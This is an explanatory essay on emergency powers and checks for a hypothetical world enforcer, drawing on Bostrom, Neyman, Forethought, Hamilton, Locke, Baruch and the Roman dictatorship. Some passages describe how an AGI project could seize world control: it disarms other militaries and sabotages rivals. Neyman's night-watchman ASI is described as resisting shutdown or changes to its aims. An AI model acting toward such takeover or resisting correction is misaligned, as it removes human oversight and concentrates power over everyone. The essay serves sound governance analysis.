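# Emergency powers for a world enforcer and the trade-off between speed and checks

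## Background on world enforcers and emergency powers

A world enforcer is a single authority with enough power to enforce a small set of rules on every state, company and person. No such authority exists today. Its proponents usually want it to be able to stop a handful of catastrophes anywhere on Earth, such as a war of conquest, an engineered pandemic or the building of an AI system that nobody can control. Emergency powers give an executive more discretion, by loosening checks or suspending rights, on the ground that a threat makes this necessary. A check is a step that lets someone other than the holder of a power block, limit, end or punish its use.

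A world enforcer might have to act within hours or minutes to prevent a catastrophe, while courts, votes and inquiries take days or years. Waiting for them could let the catastrophe happen, but acting without them would leave the enforcer unchecked, and an abuse on that scale could be as hard to undo as the catastrophe itself. Political thinkers have argued about the same trade-off within single countries for centuries. Some hold that an emergency needs one quick decision-maker, some that a constitution can create a temporary office with fixed limits, and some that law cannot contain emergency power at all.

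### The singleton and the narrow enforcer

The broadest concept here is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) describes in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency's powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

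Bostrom uses "agency" loosely. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code, if enough people adopted it and could make the rest comply. All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every side wants to end but is afraid to leave first.

A full world government is one of many kinds of singleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines it as all humankind united under one common political authority, and traces the idea back through Dante, who wanted a universal monarch to judge disputes between rulers of equal rank. Immanuel Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy, because he thought laws lose their force as a government extends its range. For the world as it was, he preferred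 a federation of free states with no state-like power of its own. In 1713, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre had proposed something between the two, a league of European princes who would give up the right to make war on each other and jointly attack any member that broke the treaty.

An enforcer can be narrow in the sense that it has one main job, as Saint-Pierre's league did. Bostrom had already allowed for a machine of this type, which would act only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" and which the people living under it would hardly notice. Eric Neyman (2025) developed the idea in more detail in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. The term "night-watchman" comes from the "night-watchman state", a concept in political theory that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised.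 Such a state protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does nothing else.

Neyman proposes a global version of that minimal state. His system would stop countries from invading each other, stop large-scale bioterrorism, and stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI system that might defeat it. National governments would still handle murders and ordinary disputes. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If the warning failed, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would not decide larger matters, such as how to use the energy of a star, but countries could later agree to form a full world government to settle them.

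Neyman's list gets longer as the essay goes on, though. He also wants the system to block premature claims to space, prevent AI-enforced authoritarianism, and stop "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion. Deciding whether a threat made in a negotiation counts as extortion takes much more judgement than deciding whether an army has crossed a border, and an enforcer that policed extortion would be ruling on everyday diplomacy.

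Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very advanced AI could go, describes a similar design for settlements around other stars in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). Every departing probe would carry an AI system that enforced a universal code against violating property rights, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The settlers would otherwise govern themselves, although Forethought leaves open whether the system should also collect taxes for public goods. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without a strong guarantee that the system would enforce only the narrow code.

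That condition matters because a narrow enforcer needs broad capabilities to carry out its narrow mandate. To stop a great power's army or a hidden laboratory, it has to be stronger than any state and able to see into many places. Neyman's system would be by far the most capable AI in the world and would make sure it stayed so. Forethought's would hold a decisive strategic advantage over its whole colony, meaning enough of a lead to win any contest there. Both probably qualify as singletons on Bostrom's definition, since they could control taxation and territory if they tried. Such an enforcer stays narrow only as long as something holds it to its mandate, and an emergency is the most obvious occasion for it to exceed that mandate.

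### How an AI project could become a world government

A world enforcer could arise without a treaty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sketches how the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the thinking work people do) might become a de facto world government.

The argument assumes that the builders can make the system follow their intentions. They must then decide who has the final say when its written instructions are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the system then sped up AI research so much that superintelligence soon followed, a process known as an intelligence explosion, the project could gain a large enough lead to dominate the rest of the world unless other actors quickly stepped in. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very rapidly,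 disarm every other military without bloodshed, and block rival projects by sabotage, persuasion or force. It could also choose to hand power back, for example by giving the trained models to political leaders, but that decision would be its own.

How plausible this is depends on how fast the explosion runs, how long it lasts, how far the project can get without outside suppliers, and who runs the project. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in charge of the world, because its home government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does, and can take it over. A government project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold the parts that advanced chips require, until they got access to the models. A consortium of governments would be harder to stop this way, since it could include the whole chip supply chain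 and leave fewer adversaries outside.

Forethought nevertheless favours a consortium of democratic countries, governed under an explicitly interim arrangement, because the other members could oppose a member government that turned authoritarian. This design gives up some outside checks and relies on checks among the members. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how well the members can restrain each other once they jointly control the world's strongest system, and Forethought's short note does not settle it.

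The note is work in progress on a line of research its author does not currently plan to pursue, and its governance proposals are weakly held. It also lists other possible outcomes, including one in which competitors soon catch up and governments adapt to AGI without much trouble. It claims only that nobody can currently rule out a very fast and very concentrated explosion. That possibility matters for emergency powers because a project that rose this way could have a world enforcer's strength before anyone had written a list of prohibitions for it or set up a body to authorise its actions.

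### What counts as emergency power

A narrow enforcer uses emergency power when it skips a step in its normal procedure or overrides a protection, and the people in charge justify this by necessity. Blocking a listed act by the normal procedure is part of its ordinary work. In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) gives a definition of emergency power that fits this case well, partly because he meant it to cover international bodies such as the UN Security Council and the World Health Organization as well as national governments.

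He defines emergency power along two dimensions. Power expands horizontally when the executive takes on functions that normally belong to a legislature or a court, or escapes their control. For example, a cabinet may make law by decree where parliament would normally vote. Power expands vertically when the people under authority have fewer rights and less legal protection, for example when police hold suspects without letting a judge review their detention.

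Both dimensions come in degrees. On the vertical one, mild measures affect only procedural rights, harsher ones suspend the substance of some rights, and the most extreme leave people with no legal protection at all, as in Kreuder-Sonnen's example of the detention camp at Guantánamo. At the world level, the governed include states as well as people. He compares a state's territorial integrity to a person's right to life and physical integrity, since both bar those in authority from certain acts. So an enforcer that raided a laboratory without the host country's permission would be expanding its powers vertically, by cutting into that country's rights. One that added a prohibition to its own list, when a council of states was supposed to vote on it, would be expanding them horizontally.

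The other element in the definition is the appeal to necessity. Those in power must defend an exceptional measure by pointing to an exceptional threat, though Kreuder-Sonnen does not require that the emergency be real or formally declared. This defence is hard to contest because, once officials have tied a measure to survival, critics who complain about its side effects seem to be missing the point. They have to dispute the threat itself, which the executive usually knows more about. A world enforcer would make this problem worse. If only its own monitoring could detect a dangerous training run or a hidden pathogen, outsiders would have little evidence except its word.

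Emergency power is not illegitimate by definition. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that it reduces democratic control but may still be a last resort against greater harm, or a way for a gridlocked body to act.

### Checks before, during and after

A check can apply before, during or after an action. Before the action, someone has to authorise it, as a judge does with a search warrant. During the action, someone can order it to stop, as a legislature does when it votes to end a state of emergency. Afterwards, a court or an inquiry can review what happened and punish those responsible.

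Urgency presses hardest on authorisation, because authorisation is the only one of these that the action has to wait for. Suppose the harm becomes irreversible at a time *T* after someone detects the threat, and that carrying out the response takes time *a*. The time available for authorisation, *c*, then has a ceiling:

*c* ≤ *T* − *a*

If a laboratory is six hours from releasing a pathogen and a team needs four hours to reach it, whoever must approve the raid has two hours to decide. If the rules require approval from a court that needs two days, the enforcer must either break the rules or allow the release. A faster response helps a little because it leaves more time for approval, but when the release is only minutes away, no group of people could meet and decide in time.

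People who want speed often offer the power to stop an action and the power to review it afterward as substitutes for prior approval, because neither appears in the inequality. The power to stop an action works only if the action lasts long enough for someone to use it, so a response that takes minutes escapes this check too. Review does not delay the action, but it cannot undo an irreversible one. And if no catastrophe happened, reviewers may never know whether the enforcer prevented one or attacked an innocent laboratory.

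An enforcer also cannot reduce its need for authorisation by letting offenders act first and punishing them later. Forethought argues that retroactive punishment would not suffice if a single rogue star system could destroy everything, and the same reasoning holds for a pathogen that could kill billions. The enforcer has to act on a prediction, which is when a second opinion beforehand would be most useful. Neyman proposes building that second opinion into the enforcer, with one AI system deciding what to do, another verifying that the decision falls within the mandate, and a third carrying it out. This could make *c* very small, but it also means that no person gives approval.

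### Why the world case is harder than the national one

Bostrom lists ways that other countries can help when a national government abuses an emergency. Other states might invade or intervene, some of the population might emigrate, and the example of a better-run society might inspire reform or revolution. None of these would work against a bad singleton. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin gives historical examples. Foreign armies overthrew Nazi Germany, and the example of freer societies helped bring down the Soviet bloc. A global tyranny would face no rival government that could do either.

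Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the emergency powers of present-day international bodies depend on states' acquiescence, and in particular on at least the implicit consent of the most powerful members, who can withdraw funds or question a body's authority. An enforcer strong enough to overrule a great power would no longer need that consent, so every check on it would have to work from inside, through procedures that it continued to obey. In Neyman's design, for example, the night watchman should resist every attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed when it was created.

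Small risks also add up over time when no outside power could end a world dictatorship. Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of falling to dictatorship. He puts the chance of a fall within a century at 37 per cent, but that is the chance that the democracy survives (0.99 to the power of 100). The chance that it falls is about 63 per cent. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, it is still about 10 per cent. The 1 per cent is an illustration, not an estimate, and Somin guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two is far below one half even if someone founds a world government. The same calculation applies to emergencies if each carries some small chance that the enforcer never gives its extra powers back. Somin is not confident that a constitution would prevent this, because constitutional safeguards in federations such as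 the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to weaken in crises.

People could not escape a bad world government by moving abroad, as they sometimes can with a bad national one. Somin considers such "foot voting" a better check than the ballot, because people who move change which laws they live under, while a single vote almost never changes an election. He grants that voters in a democratic world government could still remove their rulers. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi goes further in *The controversial case for a world government*, arguing that a world government need not bring global tyranny and may be more desirable than people assume.

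A narrow enforcer would leave people more freedom to move from one country's laws to another's than a full world government would. But they could not escape the enforcer's own prohibitions or the surveillance needed to apply them. How much freedom they lost would depend on how many prohibitions there were and who could add to them in an emergency.

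## The case for a single quick decision-maker

Alexander Hamilton made the classic defence of giving executive power to one person in *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788, when the American states were deciding whether to ratify their new constitution. Many people thought the proposed president looked too much like a king. Hamilton answered that a republic needs a vigorous executive, and that the public can hold one person to account more easily than a committee. He was writing about ordinary government, but the case for a quick world enforcer starts from the same premises.

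### Why Hamilton wanted one person

Hamilton thinks a government needs "energy", the capacity to decide and act quickly and firmly, to repel foreign attacks, apply the laws steadily, and protect property and liberty from factions. He argues that a feeble executive carries out the laws badly, which makes for bad government however good it looks on paper. He cites Rome, which often relied on the absolute power of one man, the dictator, against invaders and would-be tyrants at home. The dictatorship was a temporary office with its own limits, which Hamilton does not discuss.

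In Federalist No. 70, Hamilton says an energetic executive needs unity, duration in office, adequate financial support and sufficient powers. Most of the essay is about unity. He argues that one person will generally show more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than any group, and that these qualities diminish as the group grows.

Hamilton blames much of the trouble with groups on pride. People oppose a plan because they had no part in making it, or because someone they dislike did. If colleagues consult and then overrule them, they feel bound in honour to make the plan fail. He can tolerate this in a legislature, where disagreement slows bad laws and opposition has to stop after the vote. In an executive, it can obstruct every step of carrying out a decision. He thinks the objection applies almost as strongly to a single chief who needs the consent of a council.

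This explanation is about people, so it may not apply to a world enforcer made up of AI systems. A council of heads of government would have every fault on Hamilton's list, but Neyman's design, in which one AI system decides, another verifies and a third carries out the decision, might have few of them. The verifying system could reject a plan in a fraction of a second, and it has no obvious reason to sabotage the plan later out of wounded pride. If that is right, an automated enforcer could divide its power without losing much speed, and the argument for unity would mostly be an argument against adding human approval.

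Hamilton's other main argument is that people know whom to blame when one person decides. A chief with a council can always claim that the council overruled him, or that it was too divided to agree on anything better. In New York, the governor shared the power to appoint officials with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public could not tell who was at fault. This matters to Hamilton mainly because officials lose the public's trust far more often than they commit crimes. Courts can punish crimes, but only public censure can deal with other misconduct, and the public has to know whom to censure.

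Hamilton also denies that a small group is safer than one person, because its members can conspire and together have more influence than any one of them would alone. His example is the Decemvirs, the ten men who usurped power in Rome. A group protects liberty only when it is too large to conspire easily, and a group that large would be slow. On this reasoning, an emergency council of about ten members would be both slower and more dangerous than a single decision-maker. Many proposals for a world authority put a body of roughly that size at the top, such as a security council or a small consortium of governments. But Hamilton was thinking of colleagues with shared interests, and the governments of rival countries might find it harder to conspire.

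Hamilton wanted the executive to be safe as well as quick. Alongside the ingredients of energy, he listed two conditions of safety, "a due dependence on the people" and "a due responsibility". His president would meet both while working under laws that Congress had made.

### Locke's power to act against the law

A century earlier, John Locke had defended a wider discretion in the *Second Treatise of Government*. He uses "prerogative" to mean a ruler's power to act for the public good where the law is silent, and sometimes against the law. He points out that a legislature is not always in session and is usually too large to act quickly. Lawmakers also cannot foresee every accident, so a rigid rule can do harm. The law protects an innocent man's house, for example, but his neighbours may have to pull it down to stop a fire spreading from next door. An enforcer would be in much the same position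 if it destroyed an innocent laboratory's samples because a dangerous pathogen had contaminated them.

Locke limits prerogative by its purpose. People allow it because it serves them, and they can take back any part of it by passing a law. But he thinks they rarely question it while a ruler uses it tolerably well, and that the wisest and best English princes had the most of it. A worse successor then claims the same latitude as a right of the office, so Locke endorses an old saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to their people's liberties. The same could happen with a world enforcer if its first few illegal raids prevented catastrophes. States would probably stop objecting to the raids, and whoever controlled the enforcer later would inherit powers that nobody had voted for.

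Locke also asks who judges whether a ruler has used prerogative properly. He answers that there is "no judge on earth" if the legislature meets only when the ruler calls it. The people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means resisting by force. He does not think this leads to constant disorder, because people resist only when the majority feels the harm, and a wise prince never lets things go that far. In his account, then, the last restraint on a ruler is the fear of revolt, and an enforcer that could disarm a great power's army would have little reason to fear a revolt.

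### Why courts might defer in an emergency

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have made a modern case for executive speed, written mainly about American courts. Their *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) contrasts two views of what a constitution should do in an emergency. On the "strict" view, its rules apply as usual, while on the "accommodation" view, courts let the government relax or suspend them. Posner and Vermeule criticise the strict view, and in their later book *Terror in the Balance* they argue that judges should uphold an emergency measure if the government has any rational basis for it, which means almost always. They add that judges have done this while emergencies lasted.

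Posner and Vermeule argue that the executive has more information and expertise about security than a court or a legislature, and can act faster. The executive will still make mistakes, but they see little reason to expect that intervention by judges or legislators would improve matters on average. *Accommodating Emergencies* discusses two costs that civil libertarians say judges overlook. Deference to the executive may damage institutions long after the emergency has passed, and fear may lead to bad policy during the emergency. Posner and Vermeule are sceptical of both claims.

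Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, also question the idea that courts should take special care to protect foreigners in an emergency. The usual reason for such care is that foreigners have no vote. Posner and Vermeule reply that democracy fails no more often in emergencies than in normal times, and that courts are less able to correct its failures in an emergency. This part of their case applies poorly to a world enforcer, because anyone without a vote in the body that controls it would be in the foreigners' position, and that could be most of the world's population.

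*Foolish Deference*, a reply to Posner and Vermeule's book from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, doubts that the executive's advantages in speed and information make its decisions better than those of courts. It also complains that Posner and Vermeule argue so abstractly that they can dismiss any particular counterexample. This is a fair worry about a claim about averages, since one disastrous detention policy does not refute it and there is no agreed way to compute the average.

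Others accept some deference but want courts to check the facts. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, recommends that judges stop deferring when they have reason to believe officials are lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it. According to an article in The Dispatch, American courts have mostly refused to let President Trump define "invasion" but have often accepted his claim that one was happening.

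A world enforcer would probably have a stronger claim to deference on grounds of both information and speed, since it would know more than anyone else and might have only minutes to act. Its founders could remove much of the argument from information. A court knows less than the executive largely because nobody gives it the same information, so the founders could send the enforcer's monitoring data to an independent body as the data arrived, and give that body its own analysts. They could not make judges deliberate in minutes, so the argument from speed would still apply to the fastest threats.

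### The Baruch Plan and the veto

The United States proposed something close to a world enforcer in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because inspectors who knew less than the people they inspected would miss what those people were doing. Neyman's night watchman has to be the most capable AI system in the world for a similar reason.

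The speech is most urgent about punishment. Under its Charter, the UN could punish a country only if all five great powers agreed, so any of them could protect itself or an ally. Baruch told the commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and insisted that no veto should shield a country that broke its promise not to build or use atomic weapons.

Baruch's own figures make debate look less dangerous than that. He thought a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need 12 months, or perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. A council could meet and vote many times in 12 months. With a veto, however, one great power could block action until the bomb was ready, however long that took. Baruch's case is therefore against letting the accused or its friends block a decision. A majority vote would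 meet that objection, so his plan does not show that the world needs a single decision-maker.

The plan also contains a way to act fast without giving anyone much discretion. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five violations, including possession of a bomb, seizure of one of the Authority's plants and interference with its work. He wanted these violations to be easy to recognise. If only the Authority may lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant run by anyone else is an unambiguous warning. Countries would do most of their deliberating when they negotiated the treaty, leaving less to decide in a crisis. But Baruch did not explain who would rule on a disputed violation or who would carry out the penalty against a country that resisted.

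Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working, and would hand over control of its atomic activities in stages. Within days, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram to Washington. Each government rejected the other's offer, and the plan failed.

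The veto clause was an obstacle from the start. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling it "unrealistic" soon after the speech. But it may not have been decisive. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. Either way, the plan asked other countries to give up their veto while the United States still had the only bombs. Any country or company that builds a world enforcer first would be asking for the same kind of trust during the handover.

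### Bostrom's preventive policing

Baruch was worried about governments, but Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers what would happen if an individual could do comparable damage. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use it even if they were certain to be caught and punished, so someone has to intercept them before they act.

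Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software interprets the feed in real time. When the software flags something suspicious, an officer in a monitoring station watches the footage and can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. A state that refused to install such a system could endanger everyone else, so Bostrom thinks that for the worst technologies the world would also need a global authority able to compel states.

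Time is central to his argument. He thinks that in a bad case a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, while countries can take decades to agree on and build an institution. They would therefore have to build the surveillance system in advance and perhaps keep it on standby. Under his hypothesis, even one superpower could in theory be enough, if it were so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. That superpower would be Hamilton's single executive for the whole world, but without the condition that the executive depend on the people.

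Bostrom also expects a catastrophe to change what people will accept. He thinks that after bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. His example is a policy of preemptively imprisoning anyone whom unreliable indicators give more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. For people right at that threshold, the policy would imprison 99 innocent people for each plotter.

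Bostrom acknowledges the dangers of such powers. Surveillance could protect a dictatorship from rebellion or let an intolerant majority police everyone's opinions, and people who think they are always on the record may become more guarded and conventional. A global authority would be a "single point of failure" if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it. Building a system of "turnkey totalitarianism", as he calls it, in advance is risky even if nobody intends to misuse it. He replies that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one that a government would otherwise start in a panic. He does not conclude whether such powers would be desirable overall, and he regards the vulnerable world hypothesis itself as an open question.

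One of his proposed safeguards conflicts with Hamilton's case for unity. He suggests a surveillance system that works only while several independent parties give their permission, and that shows each decision-maker only the information they need. The parties could give standing permission for a narrow list of searches, so the requirement need not slow the search for a known threat. It would slow any use outside the list, where abuse is most likely, and also the response to a technology that nobody had thought to list.

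### Jefferson on the appeal to necessity

American politicians had argued about dictatorship before Hamilton invoked Rome. Members of Virginia's legislature proposed appointing a dictator in December 1776, and again in June 1781, when British troops were raiding the state. Thomas Jefferson attacked both proposals in *Notes on the State of Virginia*. By his account, the dictator would have held every legislative, executive and judicial power, including the power of life and death. He also wrote that the second proposal fell only a few votes short. Jefferson was not a neutral witness, since his term as governor had just ended when that proposal came up.

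He argues that the legislators had no right to give away powers the people had only lent them. If an emergency did dissolve the government, its powers would return to the people and would not pass to a dictator. He also points out that Virginia came through both crises without a dictator, and that other states survived worse invasions under their republican governments, as Massachusetts did under committees. He rejects the Roman precedent because Rome's temporary tyrant eventually became a permanent one.

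Jefferson's legal argument applies directly to a world enforcer. Governments also hold borrowed powers, so on his reasoning a treaty could not give an enforcer unlimited emergency authority unless the people of each country had agreed to it. His factual argument is harder to apply. Virginia could test whether it needed a dictator by doing without one, because the state could survive a British raid. Nobody could safely run the same test with a pathogen that might kill billions. But Jefferson's evidence does support requiring anyone who asks for unlimited power in a crisis to show that the ordinary procedure would fail.

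### What Hamilton could take for granted

Hamilton's two conditions of safety depend on things outside the presidency, most obviously elections. In *Federalist* 68, he wanted the president to depend only on the people for staying in office. *Federalist* 72 adds that the hope of re-election gives an official a reason to behave well, and that a long enough term gives the public time to judge his measures. A world enforcer run by elected people could have this check. An automated one would have no career to protect, although voters could still elect the council that oversees it. Their votes would matter only if the council could change or stop the system, the system obeyed, and the public knew what it had done. Hamilton praises secrecy and public censure in the same essay, but secrecy makes it harder for the public to know what to censure. This conflict would be worse for an enforcer that had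 to hide the details of a pathogen so that nobody could copy it.

Responsibility also requires someone who can be held to account. The public can shame a president, and Congress can remove him. If an AI system launched a mistaken raid, the company that trained it, the council that wrote its mandate and the officials who supplied the data might blame one another. That would bring back the evasion Hamilton feared from councils, with people saying "the system decided" instead of "I was overruled by my council". The founders could reduce it by naming one person to answer for every emergency action, even those nobody had time to approve. That person would need the power to change the system afterwards, because otherwise they would take the blame for something they could not control.

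Hamilton does not list rival states among his conditions of safety, probably because he had no reason to imagine a world without them. They were a large part of why he wanted an energetic executive, since he puts defence against foreign attack first among its uses. They also limited what any president could do to the rest of the world. Once a world enforcer had succeeded, it would face no comparable rival, so it would not be limited in this way and would not need speed against foreign armies. It would still need speed against threats such as hidden laboratories and rogue AI systems.

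Money is the support that a designer could most easily copy. In *Federalist* 72, Hamilton describes the executive as spending public money in line with what the legislature has appropriated, so a president who wants a longer war has to ask for funds. An enforcer that relied on yearly payments from member states would also have to ask, as international organisations do now, unless it could support itself. Even Baruch's Authority would have owned the world's main atomic plants and could have leased out their materials, which might have given it an income of its own. An AI project that automated most of the economy could pay for everything it needed. To keep this check, other people would have to control something the enforcer could not make for itself, such as its chips or electricity, and be able to cut off the supply without the enforcer stopping them.

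## The case for a temporary emergency office with fixed limits

Hamilton used the Roman dictatorship to argue for one-man power, and Jefferson used it to argue against it. It is also the best-known evidence for a position between theirs, that a state can lend one person great power for one task under its constitution and then get it back. In the early Roman Republic, a dictator was a lawful official with a temporary job, and for about three centuries Rome named one roughly every four years. Whether a world enforcer could copy this arrangement depends on what made the dictators leave office.

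### How Rome made a dictator

Rome normally split executive power between two consuls, elected by the people for one year, who could veto each other. This guarded against a new king but could cause deadlock. The Romans had no written constitution and relied on custom, so the historian Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, reconstructs their solution from Roman practice.

The Senate, a council of former magistrates that could advise but not command, usually decided when a crisis needed a dictator. It advised the consuls to name one, and they almost always did. Livy, the main Roman historian of the period, records one refusal, in 431 BC. It ended when the tribunes, whom ordinary citizens elected to protect them, forced the consuls to name a dictator. A consul could choose anyone except himself. In 249 BC Publius Claudius Pulcher, who had bungled a command and resented the Senate's advice, named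 his own freedman, a former slave. The choice was valid, but it caused such outrage that the freedman had to resign.

The procedure therefore stopped a consul from naming himself dictator, but it depended on reaching a consul. In 217 BC, after Hannibal had destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene, the only consul who could name a dictator was away from Rome, and Carthaginian troops made it hard to get a message to him. The people broke with custom and elected Quintus Fabius Maximus themselves. Livy tells this story in the extracts collected as *Livy, Polybius and Plutarch on Fabius Maximus*.

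Each dictator took office for a stated purpose. The most common formula was "for the business to be done", which in practice meant a war. Other dictators were appointed to hold elections, to end civil unrest and, once, to replace the many senators who had died in battle. The dictator then chose a deputy, the Master of the Horse. According to Livy, citizens could not appeal against a dictator's orders as they could against a consul's. Plutarch adds in *Fabius Maximus* (Perseids text) that a dictator could imprison people and put them to death without trial.

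The dictator resigned when he had finished the task or, on the traditional account, after six months at the latest. Cincinnatus, the most famous dictator, resigned after 15 days in 458 BC, and he or a relative resigned after 21 days in 439. Devereaux thinks ambition encouraged early resignation, because the office was so short that a man gained little by clinging to it, while leaving early earned him a reputation for public spirit. The consuls stayed in office throughout, so normal government carried on.

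### What held a dictator back

Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, wrote that every magistrate except the tribunes lost office when a dictator took over. Modern historians mostly reject this. In a master's thesis, *A New Perspective on the Early Roman Dictatorship, 501-300 B.C.* (2010), Easton goes further and argues that early dictators had no more authority than consuls and served as extra commanders. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Mark Wilson takes a middle view in his book *Dictator* (2022), where he holds that a dictator outranked the consuls, but only on matters within his task.

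According to Devereaux, a dictator could propose laws to an assembly but could not make them on his own, and he had no power over the tribunes. Livy describes how these limits worked in practice. In 363 BC a consul appointed Lucius Manlius dictator to hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall. When Manlius started enlisting soldiers for a war, the tribunes opposed him until he resigned. Manius Valerius, a dictator in 494 BC, defeated a foreign enemy and then urged the Senate to compromise with the plebeians, the common citizens. He resigned when the senators refused.

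Later admirers of the office believed that its fixed rules required a dictator to leave within six months and forbade him to alter the constitution. *Roman Dictatorship*, by the legal theorist van den Berge, draws on recent scholarship that undermines both beliefs. The legal historian Marc de Wilde found that six of 94 recorded dictators stayed well beyond six months, and no surviving source reports a dispute about it. The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar found seven who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government. In practice, a dictator seems to have been expected to stay no longer than his task required. Wilson found only one man in 66 cases who tried to stay beyond his mandate.

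Van den Berge attributes this to *fides publica*, or public trust. Romans believed the community entrusted a magistrate with his power, and abusing it violated religion and morality as well as law. Díaz Fernández (2023), in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship*, reports that Wilson similarly concludes that custom mattered more than any statute. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman, who would require a larger majority each time a legislature renews emergency powers, credits the Roman office with rigid formal limits. If custom restrained dictators more than those limits did, a treaty that copied only the limits would leave out the stronger restraint.

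### How much the Roman record proves

Devereaux counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, held by roughly 70 men, none of whom seized the state. But many of these dictators faced no emergency. Easton's lists give a purpose for almost every dictatorship, and of about 80 entries, 21 were for holding elections and six for festivals or rituals. After 300 BC, most dictators were appointed for routine tasks. Of the 21 listed from then until 202, only two or three fought a war, depending on how one classes Fabius.

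The early record is also unreliable. Livy wrote more than four centuries after the first dictators. The historian Timothy Cornell, quoted in *Roman Republic* on the website Key to Umbria, considers many of the dictatorships before 367 BC extremely uncertain. Both dictatorships attributed to Cincinnatus fall in that period. Cornell trusts the record more after 366. He also dismisses as a fabrication four "dictator years", in which the official lists show a dictator ruling without consuls. Easton cites a suggestion that they were added after Caesar's time to justify his own yearly dictatorships.

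Without the routine cases and the doubtful early ones, about 30 military dictators remain. Their clean record is good but not overwhelming evidence. If each had carried a 5 per cent chance of disaster, Rome would still have had about a one-in-five chance of getting through all 30 safely. For a world enforcer, whose first failure might be permanent, a 5 per cent risk per emergency would be terrible.

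The dictators' record was also less clean than the absence of coups suggests. A law of 367 BC had opened one of the two consulships to plebeians. In Livy's account, several dictators around 350 BC tried to use their control of elections to give both posts to patricians, the old aristocracy. One, Gaius Julius, was appointed to meet an Etruscan threat that turned out to be groundless, but did not step down at once. Another, Lucius Furius Camillus, succeeded in 350 and was elected consul himself in the vote he ran. This looks a lot like abuse, although Van den Berge writes that none was reported before the first century BC. Rome's institutions survived it because the dictators left office and the plebeians could contest the next election.

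### Why Machiavelli and Rousseau wanted such an office

Machiavelli, in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, gives the classic argument for creating the office in advance. Republics ordinarily act slowly because no council or magistrate can do much alone, and reconciling their views takes time. When a threat cannot wait, a republic with no lawful way to act quickly must either keep its laws and perish or break them to survive. He thinks breaking them does harm even when it works, because people get used to seeing the law broken for good ends and somebody later breaks it for bad ones.

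Machiavelli was also replying to writers who blamed the dictatorship for Caesar's tyranny. He argues that Caesar had an army and would have found another title if that one had not existed. In his view, power that citizens seize damages a republic, whereas the Romans gave the dictator his power lawfully, for a limited time and a particular danger, while the Senate, consuls and tribunes kept theirs.

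Machiavelli admits in the next chapter of the *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius* that electing officials lawfully was not enough to prevent tyranny. The Roman people freely elected the Decemvirs, the ten men Hamilton also used as a warning, but the ten still became tyrants. Machiavelli explains that the Romans gave them absolute power for a year or more and suspended the consuls, the tribunes and the right of appeal, so nobody was left to watch them.

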